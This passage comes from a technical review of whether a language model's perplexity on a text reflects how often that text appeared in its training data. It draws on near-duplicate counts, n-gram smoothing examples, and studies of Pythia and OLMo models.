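| Order reversed for 10% of token pairs | 0.53 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Two near-copies with a tenth of their tokens replaced therefore had a larger effect together than one exact copy. Three other models, from Google, Microsoft and Meta, gave similar results for replaced tokens.

Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. When the team replaced 15 tokens with random ones, making parts of the passage nonsense, each near-copy was still worth 0.43, more than any of the paraphrases. The paraphrases that worked best also kept the most of the original wording. GPT-4o's versions shared an average of 29 four-token runs with the original, and Llama's shared about 8. However, these results concern how fairly small models memorise a particular string. A paraphrase may do more to teach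 a model a fact or to make a type of sentence predictable to it.

Near-copies are common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues took 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token dataset whose developers had already removed near-identical documents. They searched 5% of the dataset and estimated from this that each sequence had, on average, about 4,000 other versions that differed by at most 14 token edits, and more than 20,000 that differed by at most 50. Some of these come from templated text, such as Wikipedia's articles on small French towns, which use nearly the same sentences with different names and figures.

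The measured values give a rough idea of how much an exact count would miss here. Each of the 4,000 closest versions has at least 0.6 times the effect of an exact copy, and each of the rest has about 0.2 times or more. If these effects are additive, such a sequence has the effect of at least 7,000 exact copies, although its exact-match count is 1,000. The team chose heavily repeated sequences, so this ratio doesn't apply to text in general.

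In *Mosaic Memory* (2024), the same researchers had reported a similar pattern in the Pile. Of the repeated 100-token sequences they sampled, almost 30% had at least one near-copy with no more than four tokens changed, and 10% had more near-copies than exact copies. The true figures are probably higher, because the search for near-copies covered only sequences that themselves occurred at least twice. If the number of near-copies varies this much, two sequences with the same number of exact copies can have had very different amounts of exposure.

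No tool yet counts near-copies in trillions of tokens as easily as infini-gram counts exact copies. *SoftMatcha* (2025) allows more flexible pattern searches, but only in collections of billions of words. Shilov and colleagues searched only a twentieth of SlimPajama because comparing every pair of sequences would have taken too much computation.

### What counts have predicted

Despite these gaps, counts have predicted some of what models can do. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often numbers occurred in the Pile and gave arithmetic problems to models trained on it. The models did better on problems with common numbers, and in some cases accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of terms than for the least frequent tenth. This suggests the models had not learned a general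 method of calculating. But common numbers are also often small or round, and multiplying by 20 is easier than by 37 even for someone who has seen both equally often.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted facts instead of strings. For each trivia question, they counted the documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, in any wording. The accuracy of Bloom, the multilingual model from the previous section, rose from about 25% for questions with around 10 such documents to over 55% for those with around 10,000. This kind of count includes paraphrases of a fact, but also documents that mention both the subject and the answer without stating the fact.

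These models are now several generations old, and their accuracy figures are a poor guide to current ones. More recently, *Infini-gram* tested how well counts can predict text without a neural network. The program found the longest stretch of preceding text that occurred anywhere in the Pile, and predicted the next token from what had followed it there. On documents held out of the index, this method gave the correct token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a method that used only the four preceding tokens. When the matching stretch was at least 15 tokens long, the rate was above 75%. How often the stretch occurred made little difference, so a single long match was more useful for prediction than many short ones.

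### Correlations and experiments on the data

Most studies of counts compare common texts with rare ones. Common texts also tend to be simpler, better edited and surrounded by related material, so a correlation cannot show that frequency itself caused the difference. Changing the training data and training a new model gives stronger evidence. Kandpal and colleagues did this on a smaller scale by removing the relevant documents for some questions and retraining a model, and its accuracy on those questions fell.

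*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* shows how such an experiment can go wrong when it relies on exact matches. The researchers trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They collected 50-token sequences that a model could complete word for word from the first half, removed every exact copy from the data, and retrained the model from scratch. The retrained models still completed up to 40% of the removed sequences. The researchers searched the data for a small random sample of these and found near-copies of every one.

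They then removed the sequences more aggressively, deleting any passage that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of them. The share the model could still complete fell to about 1%, and much of what remained was simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. An exact-match count of zero is therefore weak evidence that a model never had a chance to learn a text. A model can also complete a sequence that follows an obvious pattern without having seen any version of it.

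Other experiments add text instead of removing it. *Hubble* (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data at randomly chosen rates. It trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, along with matching models without the insertions. Because the rates were random, differences in how common or well written the texts were cannot explain the results. The main finding was that models memorise a text less when the same number of copies appears in a larger corpus, so a raw count means little without the size of the training data. *Hubble* also trained models with the insertions confined to particular periods of training, because a model may forget a text that appears only early on.

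### What each method needs

Counting requires the corpus but not the model. Researchers who lack the corpus can measure the perplexity of a text they supply, provided they can get the model's log-probability for every token. A third approach requires only text that the model writes. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a test that gives a model the beginning of a document, collects several continuations and measures how much wording they share with the document's actual continuation.

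| Method | What the researcher needs | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match count | The training data, or an index of it | Copies of a string in that corpus |
| Perplexity | Log-probabilities for the input text | How predictable the text is to that model |
| N-gram coverage | Only text that the model generates | How closely the model reproduces a document |

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can obtain log-probabilities for any text, but commercial services are more restrictive. As of 2025, OpenAI's chat interface could return log-probabilities for the tokens a model generated but not for those in the prompt, and Anthropic's interface returned none. Log-probabilities for generated tokens are not enough to test a researcher's chosen text, because they cover only the model's own output.

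Outsiders can get neither counts nor perplexity for many closed models. The proxy is most useful for models with open weights and private data. But to check whether it works, researchers need both the log-probabilities and the training data, which are available for Ai2's OLMo models and for Pythia, an older family of models trained on the Pile.

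## How would frequency turn into perplexity in an ideal model?

If a language model reproduced the counts in its training data exactly, a short formula would link a text's frequency to its perplexity, and grammar, style and subject would make no separate difference. Real models depart from this ideal, but the formula shows how large the effect behind the proxy is and how quickly it shrinks as texts get longer.

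### From counts to perplexity

Suppose the training data contain T tokens, and let C(…) be the number of times a string occurs in them. The ideal model starts at a random position, so the probability of the first token is its share of all tokens, C(w₁) / T. The probability of each later token is the share of the preceding string's occurrences that continue with that token:

P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) = C(w₁ … wᵢ) / C(w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

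The chain rule multiplies these ratios together, and each numerator cancels the next denominator:

P(w₁ … w_N) = C(w₁)/T × C(w₁w₂)/C(w₁) × … × C(w₁ … w_N)/C(w₁ … w_N₋₁) = c/T

Only c, the number of occurrences of the whole string, and T remain. For a string of N tokens, this gives

perplexity = (T / c)^(1/N)

In an invented example, a corpus has a trillion (10¹²) tokens, and each word is one token. "Once" occurs 400 million times, "once upon" 10 million, "once upon a" 8 million and "once upon a time" 7 million. An ideal model would give the four words probabilities of 0.0004, 0.025, 0.8 and 0.875. Their product is 0.000007, or 7 million in a trillion, and the perplexity is 19.4.

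### What the derivation assumes

The main assumption is that training brings a model's probabilities close to the proportions in the training counts. Minimising surprisal pushes them in that direction. If a context occurs four times, followed three times by one word and once by another, predicting probabilities of 0.75 for the first word and 0.25 for the second gives an average surprisal of 0.562. Raising the first word's probability to 0.9 gives 0.655, and lowering it to 0.5 gives 0.693, so average surprisal is lowest when the prediction matches the word's actual share.

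In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) similarly assume, as a working hypothesis, that a model's predictions approximately match the statistics of its training data. They compare neural models to n-gram models, which estimate probabilities from counts, and cite evidence that neural models often capture the statistics of short n-grams, particularly early in training. This evidence supports the assumption much better for runs of a few tokens than for whole sentences.

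The random starting position also matters because software usually scores a text as if it opened a document. An exact model would then give the share of documents that begin with the string, which may be small even for a phrase that is common in general, such as "on the other hand".

The formula also assumes a single tokenisation for each string, although a model could produce the same characters from different tokens, for instance by spelling out a word letter by letter. According to *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025), models give every alternative some probability, though typically not much. Finally, if developers repeat some sources during training, c and T must both include the repetitions.

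### What averaging does to long texts

The table shows the ideal model's perplexity for strings of different lengths and frequencies in a trillion tokens.

| Length of string | Seen once | Seen 1,000 times | Seen 1 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 251 | 63 | 15.8 |
| 10 tokens | 15.8 | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| 50 tokens | 1.74 | 1.51 | 1.32 |
| 100 tokens | 1.32 | 1.23 | 1.15 |

For a ten-token string, a thousandfold increase in frequency cuts the perplexity in half. For a 50-token string, it only lowers it from 1.74 to 1.51. The logarithm of the formula explains why:

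average surprisal = (ln T − ln c) / N

A thousandfold difference in c changes the total surprisal by ln 1,000, or 6.9, whatever the length of the string. That is 0.69 per token for a 10-token string, but 0.14 per token for a 50-token string. A single token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 adds the same amount to the total.

*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) counts two 64-token strings in the Pile, which has 334 billion tokens by the paper's count. Part of a software licence occurs 45,000 times, and a list of Linux programming files occurs 213,000 times. The ideal model would give them perplexities of 1.28 and 1.25. A researcher would have to measure perplexity very precisely to notice that the second string is almost five times as common as the first.

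Perplexity also depends on a string's length. In the table, a five-token string seen a million times has the same perplexity as a ten-token string seen once. The ideal model's total log-probability would be a better guide to frequency, since it depends only on c/T. For a real model, the simplest precaution is to compare texts of equal length, as Lu, Zhu and colleagues did in their pilot on shopping reviews.

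Conversely, a small difference in perplexity can correspond to a very large difference in probability. If two texts of 12 tokens each have perplexities of 10 and 11, the first is about 3 times as probable as the second (1.1¹²). If they have 100 tokens each, the first is about 14,000 times as probable.

Ordinary variation in wording further obscures the effect of frequency in real models. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved that when a model generates a long text, the text's average surprisal approaches the average entropy of the model's predictions. The score of a long text therefore mostly reflects how open the choice of the next token typically was. In their analysis, chance variation in the average shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the length. The effect of frequency in the ideal model shrinks faster, in inverse proportion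 to the length itself.

Suppose that the surprisal of single tokens has a standard deviation of 2. A thousandfold difference in frequency would change the average surprisal of a 10-token text by 0.69, slightly more than the average's standard deviation of 0.63. For a 100-token text, the change would be 0.07, about a third of the standard deviation of 0.20. The proof covers only text that the model itself generates, but the surprisal of human text also varies a lot from token to token.

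### Most long texts have no frequency to measure

Suppose a real model gives a 50-token text a perplexity of 10. The text's probability is then 10⁻⁵⁰, while a single occurrence in a trillion tokens corresponds to 10⁻¹². The ideal model could never produce this score, because it gives every 50-token string that occurs at least once a perplexity of 1.74 or lower, and every other string a probability of zero and therefore an infinite perplexity.

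At a perplexity of 10, the probability of a text longer than 12 tokens is below one in a trillion, so its perplexity can't correspond to any number of exact copies. The perplexity therefore mostly reflects how predictable the parts of the text are, given what the model has learned from other texts.

Nearly all new text is in this position. Merrill and colleagues took Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was compiled and checked which of their n-grams were missing from it. They found that 5% of the two-token sequences were missing, compared with 98% of the ten-token sequences and practically all of the 100-token sequences. The ideal model would therefore give infinite perplexity to almost every new sentence of normal length.

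Liu and colleagues ran into this problem with infini-gram, even though it needs to match only the end of the preceding text. For more than half of the tokens in their test, the longest matching context had just one continuation in the corpus. That continuation was correct about 75% of the time. Otherwise, the actual token had a probability of zero, and a single zero makes the perplexity of the whole text infinite. They therefore measured perplexity only after mixing the counts with a neural model's probabilities.

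Texts with a count of zero can also differ greatly in probability. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) contrasts a sentence about a pond full of Diet Coke with a jumble of words and invented words. Probably neither had been written before, but most people would agree that the first is far more probable. A useful language model has to give the first a higher probability, so it can't simply reproduce counts.

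### How an unseen sentence can beat a seen one

Older n-gram models deal with zero counts by smoothing, which takes some probability from sequences that occurred and gives it to sequences that did not. The simplest method adds one to every count. Jurafsky and Martin apply it to questions that people asked a restaurant guide. The effective count of "want to" drops from 608 to 238, and that of "Chinese food" from 82 to about 8. Before smoothing, the first phrase was about 7 times as frequent as the second, and afterwards it appears to be 29 times as frequent. "Chinese food" loses a larger share of its count because "Chinese" is a rarer word than "want", so the added ones make up a larger part of the total for "Chinese".

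How much probability should unseen sequences get? A classic answer, the Good-Turing estimate, uses the items that occurred exactly once:

probability that the next item is new ≈ number of items seen once / total number of items drawn

If 3 million out of 10 million sampled phrases occurred only once, the chance that the next phrase is new is about 30%. LeBrun and colleagues applied this estimate to a collection of web text and found that, even after 10 million samples, the next run of three or more words had a substantial chance of being new. A model that predicts new text well must therefore give some sequences in its training data less probability than their exact share of that data.

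Another way to handle zeros is backoff. If a word never followed the previous two words in the training data, the model uses only the last one. A simple version, known as stupid backoff, multiplies the score by 0.4 each time it shortens the context. Suppose a model of this kind trains on 100 three-word sentences:

| Sentence | Occurrences | Score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| the dog slept | 60 | 0.60 | 1.19 |
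| a dog barked | 39 | 0.39 | 1.37 |
| a dog slept | 0 | 0.095 | 2.20 |
| one yak yodelled | 1 | 0.01 | 4.64 |

"A dog slept" never occurs, but it scores more than nine times as high as "one yak yodelled", which does. "A" begins 39 of the 100 sentences, and "dog" always follows it. "Slept" never follows "a dog", so the model drops the "a" and finds that "slept" follows "dog" in 60 of 99 cases:

score = 39/100 × 39/39 × 0.4 × 60/99 = 0.095

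These scores aren't quite probabilities, because the scores of all possible next words can add up to more than 1. Rescaling them would not change the order here.

An unseen sentence can also get a higher probability than one in the training data without backoff, if the model uses little context. Jurafsky and Martin give an example corpus of three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". A model trained on it that predicts each word from only the previous one gives "I am Sam" a probability of 1/9 and "I am" a probability of 2/9, although "I am" never occurs in the corpus as a complete sentence.

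Neural models have no explicit backoff rule, but they generalise further than n-gram models, which can carry over what they have learned only when the words are identical. Neural models represent words that appear in similar contexts in similar ways. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) gives the example that training on "house" in some context also raises the probability of "home" there. In the toy corpus, a neural model with a wider vocabulary might also give a good score to "a puppy slept".

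Hewitt and colleagues suggest that neural models also smooth their predictions. They describe the model's probabilities as a mixture:

model's probability = λ × true probability + (1 − λ) × nearly uniform probability

Here λ is a number close to 1 that depends on the context. Training encourages this mixture because a model that gave a token zero probability would incur an infinite loss if that token appeared. Hewitt and colleagues offer the mixture as an idealisation, and real models need not follow it exactly.

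### Variants lower the perplexity, but the score can't identify them

Generalisation is an advantage for the proxy, and Gonen and colleagues relied on it to capture variations of a prompt. In the toy corpus, the low perplexity of "a dog slept" correctly indicates that the training data contained a lot of similar text.

The same generalisation makes it impossible to work back from the score to the texts behind it. Suppose a second corpus of 100 sentences contains "a dog slept" 9 times and "it rained again" 91 times. The same kind of model would give "a dog slept" a score of 0.09, almost the same as the 0.095 in the first corpus, where the sentence never occurs. Nobody could tell from the score alone whether the training texts contained the sentence.

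In 1957, the linguist Noam Chomsky used "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as an example of a sentence that is grammatical but very improbable. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) treats a string's probability as the result of both its message and its grammaticality, and says this sentence was improbable at least when Chomsky coined it. Textbooks and articles have quoted it ever since. A modern model would probably assign it low perplexity, mainly because of those quotations, but the perplexity alone would not show whether the cause was the quotations or ordinary good grammar.

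### Do neural models misjudge rare sequences?

Even without exact counts, perplexity could still be a good guide to how common a kind of text is, provided the model estimates probabilities accurately. This is difficult to check because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. LeBrun and colleagues solved the problem by creating an artificial language. They trained a medium-sized version of GPT-2, a 2019 model design from OpenAI, on 1.5 million sentences of web text and had it generate new sentences. For each generated sentence, they could calculate the exact probability. They then trained new models on a million of these sentences and compared the models' probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 others:

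error = log-probability from the new model − true log-probability

The new models gave most of the test sentences too low a probability, and the error was larger for rarer sentences. After about five passes over the training data, one model gave the sentences in that data almost exactly their true probabilities, however rare they were, but it still gave the test sentences too low a probability. So two sentences that are equally probable in the language can have different perplexities if only one of them was in the training data.

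With 30 million training sentences instead of 1 million, the errors shrank at first and then levelled off. The medium-sized model's perplexity on new sentences fell from 25.4 to 21.6, but rare sentences still had the largest errors, which that average does not show.

To find out which strings received the missing probability, LeBrun and colleagues corrupted the test sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing up to 30 tokens, one at a time. The model gave the heavily corrupted versions too high a probability. This biases the proxy because a garbled string can have a lower perplexity than an equally rare, well-formed sentence.

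LeBrun and colleagues expected this test to be easier than one on real language, because the new models had the same design as the one that produced the sentences. But the models were small and, as the researchers acknowledge, the artificial language probably has less structure than English, so the size of the errors is a poor guide to the size of errors in current models.

Evidence on larger models is less direct. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared models' uncertainty while generating text with their average surprisal on human text. If a model's probabilities were accurate, the two would match. In models with about 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, uncertainty was too high and grew as the generated text got longer.

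The fitted trend implies that making a model ten times larger reduces its error by only about 11% on encyclopedia articles and stories, but by about 50% on computer code. The researchers attribute this difference to ordinary text having more rare items than code. In their simplified theory, the chance of generating an item that the model saw only once in training falls very slowly as the data grow, because a larger sample keeps bringing in new rare items. However, they measured averages over generated text, so the results do not show how far off the probability of any particular rare sentence is.

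Frequency is also only one influence on how well a model learns a pattern. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete et al., 2026) used artificial languages with known probabilities and controlled exactly how often a pattern occurred in the training data. One language contained strings made up only of the letter "a" and strings with an odd number of "b"s. On the odd-number strings, the error of a transformer, the design behind current language models, stopped falling even as examples became more common. An older type of neural network reached about a tenth of the transformer's error.

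They also repeated the analysis without controlling the counts, by generating many training sets and recording how often each pattern occurred. The results differed from the controlled experiment's, and the trend reversed in one group of languages. Languages that rarely produced a pattern also differed in other ways that affected how easy the pattern was to learn. Studies that correlate counts in real text with performance have the same problem.

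## How closely do real models' probabilities follow training counts?

Early in training, a language model's probabilities follow the frequencies of single words very closely. The match weakens as the model improves, and it is usually weakest in the largest models. Most of the evidence comes from the Pythia models, because their developers released the training data and many checkpoints.

### Three simple predictors

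Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, analysing over 1,400 checkpoints. Most came from 18 small models they trained themselves, using the transformer and two other architectures. The rest included Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They tested the models on about 78,000 words, each in its own sentence from the web. They excluded any sentence found in the models' training data, so no model could have memorised a whole test sentence.

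For every word, they tried to predict the model's log-probability from three quantities:

log-probability ≈ a + b₁ × log word frequency + b₂ × log 5-gram probability + b₃ × similarity to context

Word frequency is the word's share of all words in the training data. The 5-gram probability is how often the word comes next when the previous four words occur together in that data, as a share of all the times they do. For sequences that never occur, it uses the stupid backoff rule from the previous section. Similarity to context is how close the word's meaning is to that of the words around it. The weights (a and b₁ to b₃) are those that best fit each checkpoint.

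Early in training, the three quantities together explained between 86% and 98% of the word-to-word variation in log-probability, depending on the model. The share then fell, levelling off in models with under half a billion parameters and falling furthest in the largest Pythia models, where it still stayed at 50% or more.

These figures are a generous estimate of how much frequency explains. Similarity to context isn't a count, and a 5-gram probability is different from the frequency of a phrase. "Cranny" almost always follows "every nook and", so its 5-gram probability is high although the phrase is fairly rare. The tests also excluded most names and many rare words, because they used only single-token words in sentences with no capital letters after the first word.

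When the team replaced counts from a model's own training data with counts from another large English collection, the fit barely changed, presumably because word frequencies are similar in both. A good fit therefore shows that a model's probabilities reflect word frequencies in written English, but it is poor evidence that they reflect anything specific to that model's training data.

### Single words first, then longer phrases

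Suppose a text begins "a cup of". A model that has learned only word frequencies predicts "the" next, because that is the most common English word. A model that also uses the previous word still predicts "the", since "of the" is very common. A model that uses the previous two words predicts something like "coffee" or "tea".

Michaelov and colleagues found that all their models went through stages like these, in the same order. At first, the weight on word frequency rises sharply, while the weight on 5-gram probability stays near or slightly below zero. Then the weight on word frequency falls and the weight on 5-gram probability rises, until both settle. The correlations with two-word, three-word and longer sequences peak one after another. Larger models move further from the statistics of single words and short sequences than smaller ones do. But late in training, models still give common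 words more probability than the 5-gram statistics alone would predict.

Pythia's probabilities match the statistics of two-word and three-word sequences most closely at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion of the eventual 300 billion training tokens. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, found the same rise and fall on 55 short passages of running text, so the pattern does not depend on isolated sentences. They mainly studied how long people look at each word while reading, which surprisal predicts best around the point in training when it most resembles n-gram statistics.

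Evidence from languages other than English is scarce. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Chinese versions of Pythia and compared their checkpoints with n-gram statistics from Chinese Wikipedia, not from the models' own training text. The checkpoints closer to those statistics predicted reading times better in two of three datasets.

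### Surprisal and counts for 15,155 words

In *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, Momen and Zarrieß (2026) made a simpler comparison that is easier to interpret. They measured the surprisal, in context, of 15,155 words used metaphorically in writing and speech, such as "prying" in "the prying eyes of U-Boat captains". For Pythia-70M, the smallest model they tested, they also counted how often each word had occurred in the training data up to each checkpoint. The table shows the Spearman correlation between surprisal and rarity.

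| Training steps | Tokens so far | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 million | 0.30 |
| 64 | 134 million | 0.68 |
| 128 | 268 million | 0.95 |
| 512 | 1 billion | 0.78 |
| 2,000 | 4 billion | 0.63 |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 0.61 |

After 128 steps, less than a thousandth of the full training run, ranking the words by surprisal gives almost the same order as ranking them by count. By the end of training, counts explain only about 37% of the variation in the ranking. Nearly all of the decline in agreement happens in the first 2,000 steps.

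The correlation of 0.30 after a single step probably has little to do with learning. Tokenisers tend to split rare words into several tokens, and a word's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, so rare words have higher surprisal even in an untrained model. Some of the later correlation may have the same cause.

Even a correlation of 0.95 would be of limited use for treating perplexity as a proxy for training-data frequency. If each word's surprisal depended only on that word's frequency, a text's average surprisal would measure how common its words are, regardless of their order, as the score in *Adam's Law* does. The checkpoint that follows word counts most closely would therefore be a poor guide to how often a sentence occurred in the training data.

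### Larger models follow word counts less closely

Momen and Zarrieß also compared eight fully trained Pythia models. The next table shows four of them, with counts from Pythia's training data and a general estimate of how common each word is in English.

| Model | Correlation with training counts | Correlation with general English frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.51 | 0.47 |
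| Pythia-1.4B | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.44 | 0.40 |

The correlation falls with every increase in model size, and for the largest model the training counts account for about 19% of the variation in the ranking. The counts do better than general English frequency at every size, but only by about 0.04. Because the team tracked checkpoints only for the 70M model, these figures do not show when the larger models' rankings diverged from the counts.

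Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, found a similar decline with longer sequences. They used 3,085 unfinished sentences from cloze tasks, in which at least 100 people had typed the next word for each sentence. They compared Pythia models' rankings of possible next words with rankings from 5-gram statistics of Wikipedia. The correlation was 0.57 for the 70M model and 0.44 for the 2.8B model.

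One of the sentences was "He hated bees and feared encountering a". The five most likely continuations in the 160M model included "new", which is common after "a" but has nothing to do with bees. The 2.8B model's list had "colony", "swarm", "bee" and what were probably the beginnings of "hive" and "wasp". Larger models generally came closer to people's answers as they moved away from the 5-gram statistics.

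Jacobs and Grobol also tested models trained on a version of the Pile with duplicate documents removed. These models followed the Wikipedia statistics less closely, especially the smaller ones. Since the paired models otherwise had the same design, this is some evidence that repetition in the training data strengthens the match.

The correlation with single-word frequency in this study was 0.19, much lower than in the study of metaphorical words. The unfinished sentences leave few sensible choices for the next word, so context probably matters more and overall frequency less. How closely probabilities appear to follow counts therefore depends on which words and sentences researchers choose.

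In *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) had already suggested why the match weakens. They divided the words of four collections of English text into five groups by frequency. In Pythia's first 256 training steps, models of every size mainly learned to predict common words, and size made little difference until about step 1,000. From step 2,000 onwards, the larger models gave lower surprisals than the smaller ones, and by the end of training the difference was greatest for the rarest fifth of the words.

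As models get better at predicting rare words, surprisal follows word frequency less closely. In "the Tibetan herder milked his yak", a model that relies on word frequency gives "yak" a very low probability because the word is rare. A better model can use "Tibetan", "herder" and "milked" to give it a high probability, so its surprisal depends more on the context than on the word's overall frequency.

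To see how larger models predict rare words better, Oh and colleagues limited how much preceding text the models could use. Surprisal on rare words rose most in the larger models, so these models had been relying more on distant words. But they predicted rare words better even with only nine tokens of context, so they had also learned to make better use of nearby words.

### Trivia answers are a partial exception

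Larger models do not move away from every kind of count. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, counted how often related phrases from a question and its answer occurred in the same document, even if they were far apart. From these counts they estimated

P(answer phrase | question phrase) = documents containing both phrases / occurrences of the question phrase

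and compared the result with the probability that Pythia models gave the answer phrase. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the Spearman correlation was above 0.35 for three-word question phrases, and the match became closer in larger models.

On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, the match by contrast declined as models got larger. For translation and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation.

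They also tried infini-gram's longest-match method, which estimates a word's probability from counts of which words follow one another. Larger models followed these estimates less closely on both TriviaQA and MMLU, even though on TriviaQA they moved closer to counts of which things documents mention together.

Trivia results also changed during training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) applied the longest-match method to TriviaQA answers, using checkpoints of Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Agreement between the models' probabilities and the method's estimates rose, peaked and then levelled off or fell slightly, while accuracy improved mainly after the peak. The method can use sequences of any length, but most of the matches were short, with 72% at four tokens or fewer.

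Even on trivia, a correlation slightly above 0.35 leaves most of the variation unexplained. The link may be even weaker in other tests of factual knowledge. In one described later, the log-probabilities of answers barely predicted how often the relevant terms occurred.

### Word frequencies and benchmark scores

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, whose working hypothesis appeared in the previous section, tests a different link. Kim and colleagues asked whether a model does better on a benchmark when its training data use words in similar proportions. For each pair of training corpus and benchmark, they calculated

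unigram cross-entropy = −Σ Q(w) × log₂ P(w)

where Q(w) is word w's share of the benchmark, P(w) is its share of the corpus, and the sum covers all words in the benchmark. This is the average surprisal, in bits, that the benchmark's words would have for a model that had learned nothing except the corpus's word frequencies. A lower value means a closer match.

The team trained models with 400 million to 3.36 billion parameters from scratch on four collections of web text. On each of ten benchmarks, models trained on a better-matching corpus had higher accuracy. But the corpora also differed in subject and quality, so this comparison could not isolate the effect of word frequency.

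Kim and colleagues therefore varied the match within a single corpus. They selected the fifth of its documents that best matched the vocabulary of seven benchmarks and trained a new model on 70 billion tokens from that selection. With FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, the model averaged 61.9% accuracy on the seven benchmarks, compared with 59.1% for a random selection. With another collection, DCLM, the gain was about four percentage points. On four benchmarks not used for the selection, results changed less and in no consistent direction.

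This experiment gives better evidence than a comparison of ready-made corpora, but selecting documents by vocabulary also selects them by topic and style. For example, pages that use the words of a science test are likely to explain some science. Unigram cross-entropy also did not rank the corpora correctly on benchmarks of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English.

The study bears only indirectly on the proxy. On most of its benchmarks, accuracy depends on probabilities because the model's answer to a multiple-choice question is the option with the highest probability. However, Kim and colleagues did not compare the probability of any text with how often it occurred, so their results could hold even if perplexity were a poor measure of frequency.

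### Newer models with open data

Pythia's largest model, from 2023, has 12 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while the OLMo 2 models were trained on about 4 trillion. If the match between probabilities and simple counts continues to weaken as models improve, Pythia's figures probably overstate the match for current models. The OLMo studies offer some evidence, but none directly repeats the Pythia comparisons.

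*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) comes closest to answering this question. It examines how a year mentioned in a text affects the verb tense that a model predicts. The researchers counted how often years and tenses occurred together in a sample of OLMo 2's training data and used the counts to predict tense. They then compared these predictions with the model's using cross-entropy, where a lower value means a closer match. For the 1B model and an n-gram count, the value was 0.40 lower than for a random baseline after the first stage of training, and 0.19 lower after the second. OLMo 2 therefore follows the counts to some extent, at least for this narrow grammatical choice.

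*Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that average surprisal fell from 2.35 in the 1B version of OLMo 2 to 2.12 in the 7B version, which corresponds to a drop in perplexity from 10.5 to 8.3. The 2,500 most common words contributed 71% of total surprisal in the smaller model and 72.5% in the larger one. If those shares apply to the averages, the contribution of common words fell by about 8% and that of all other words by about 14%. The larger model thus improved proportionally more on less common words, as Oh and colleagues had found in older models.

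Wang and colleagues also tested OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on school mathematics. As with Pythia, they found no significant correlation between the probabilities of the solutions and the counts. The larger OLMo model's probabilities also matched the ranking based on counts less closely than the smaller model's did.

### From words to whole texts

A researcher who uses perplexity to judge a prompt usually cares about a whole sentence or paragraph, but there is much less evidence for text of that length. Merrill and colleagues came closest to testing this with exact counts. They measured Pythia-12B's surprisal on individual tokens in 5,000 documents from the Pile's test set, and counted how often the sequence ending at each token occurred in the training data.

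For sequences longer than ten tokens, surprisal on the last token was about half as much when the whole sequence had occurred in training as when only the part before the last token had. This surprisal was also lower for sequences that occurred more often, whatever their length. These results support the basic idea behind the proxy in a fairly large model and for sequences much longer than five words.

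But a quarter of the test documents shared a run of at least 50 tokens with the training data, so the results for long sequences probably depend heavily on licences and other boilerplate. The test also covers only the last token of each sequence, whereas perplexity averages over every token.

In *LMD3* (2024), Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues tried to account for paraphrases. They used a program that places texts with similar meanings close together, then measured how densely the training data surrounded each test question. To check the method, they added an exact copy and three paraphrases of each of 1,000 questions to the training data. The added texts were closer to the questions than the nearest other training texts usually were.

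The link between perplexity and the density of similar training text was inconsistent. In one analysis of MMLU questions, perplexity was lower where similar text was denser, but in another it was higher, and both results were statistically significant. For Open Orca, a collection of instructions and answers, the relationship was not significant. Similarity of meaning may be the wrong thing to count, since Shilov and colleagues found that shared wording can matter much more than shared meaning for memorisation.

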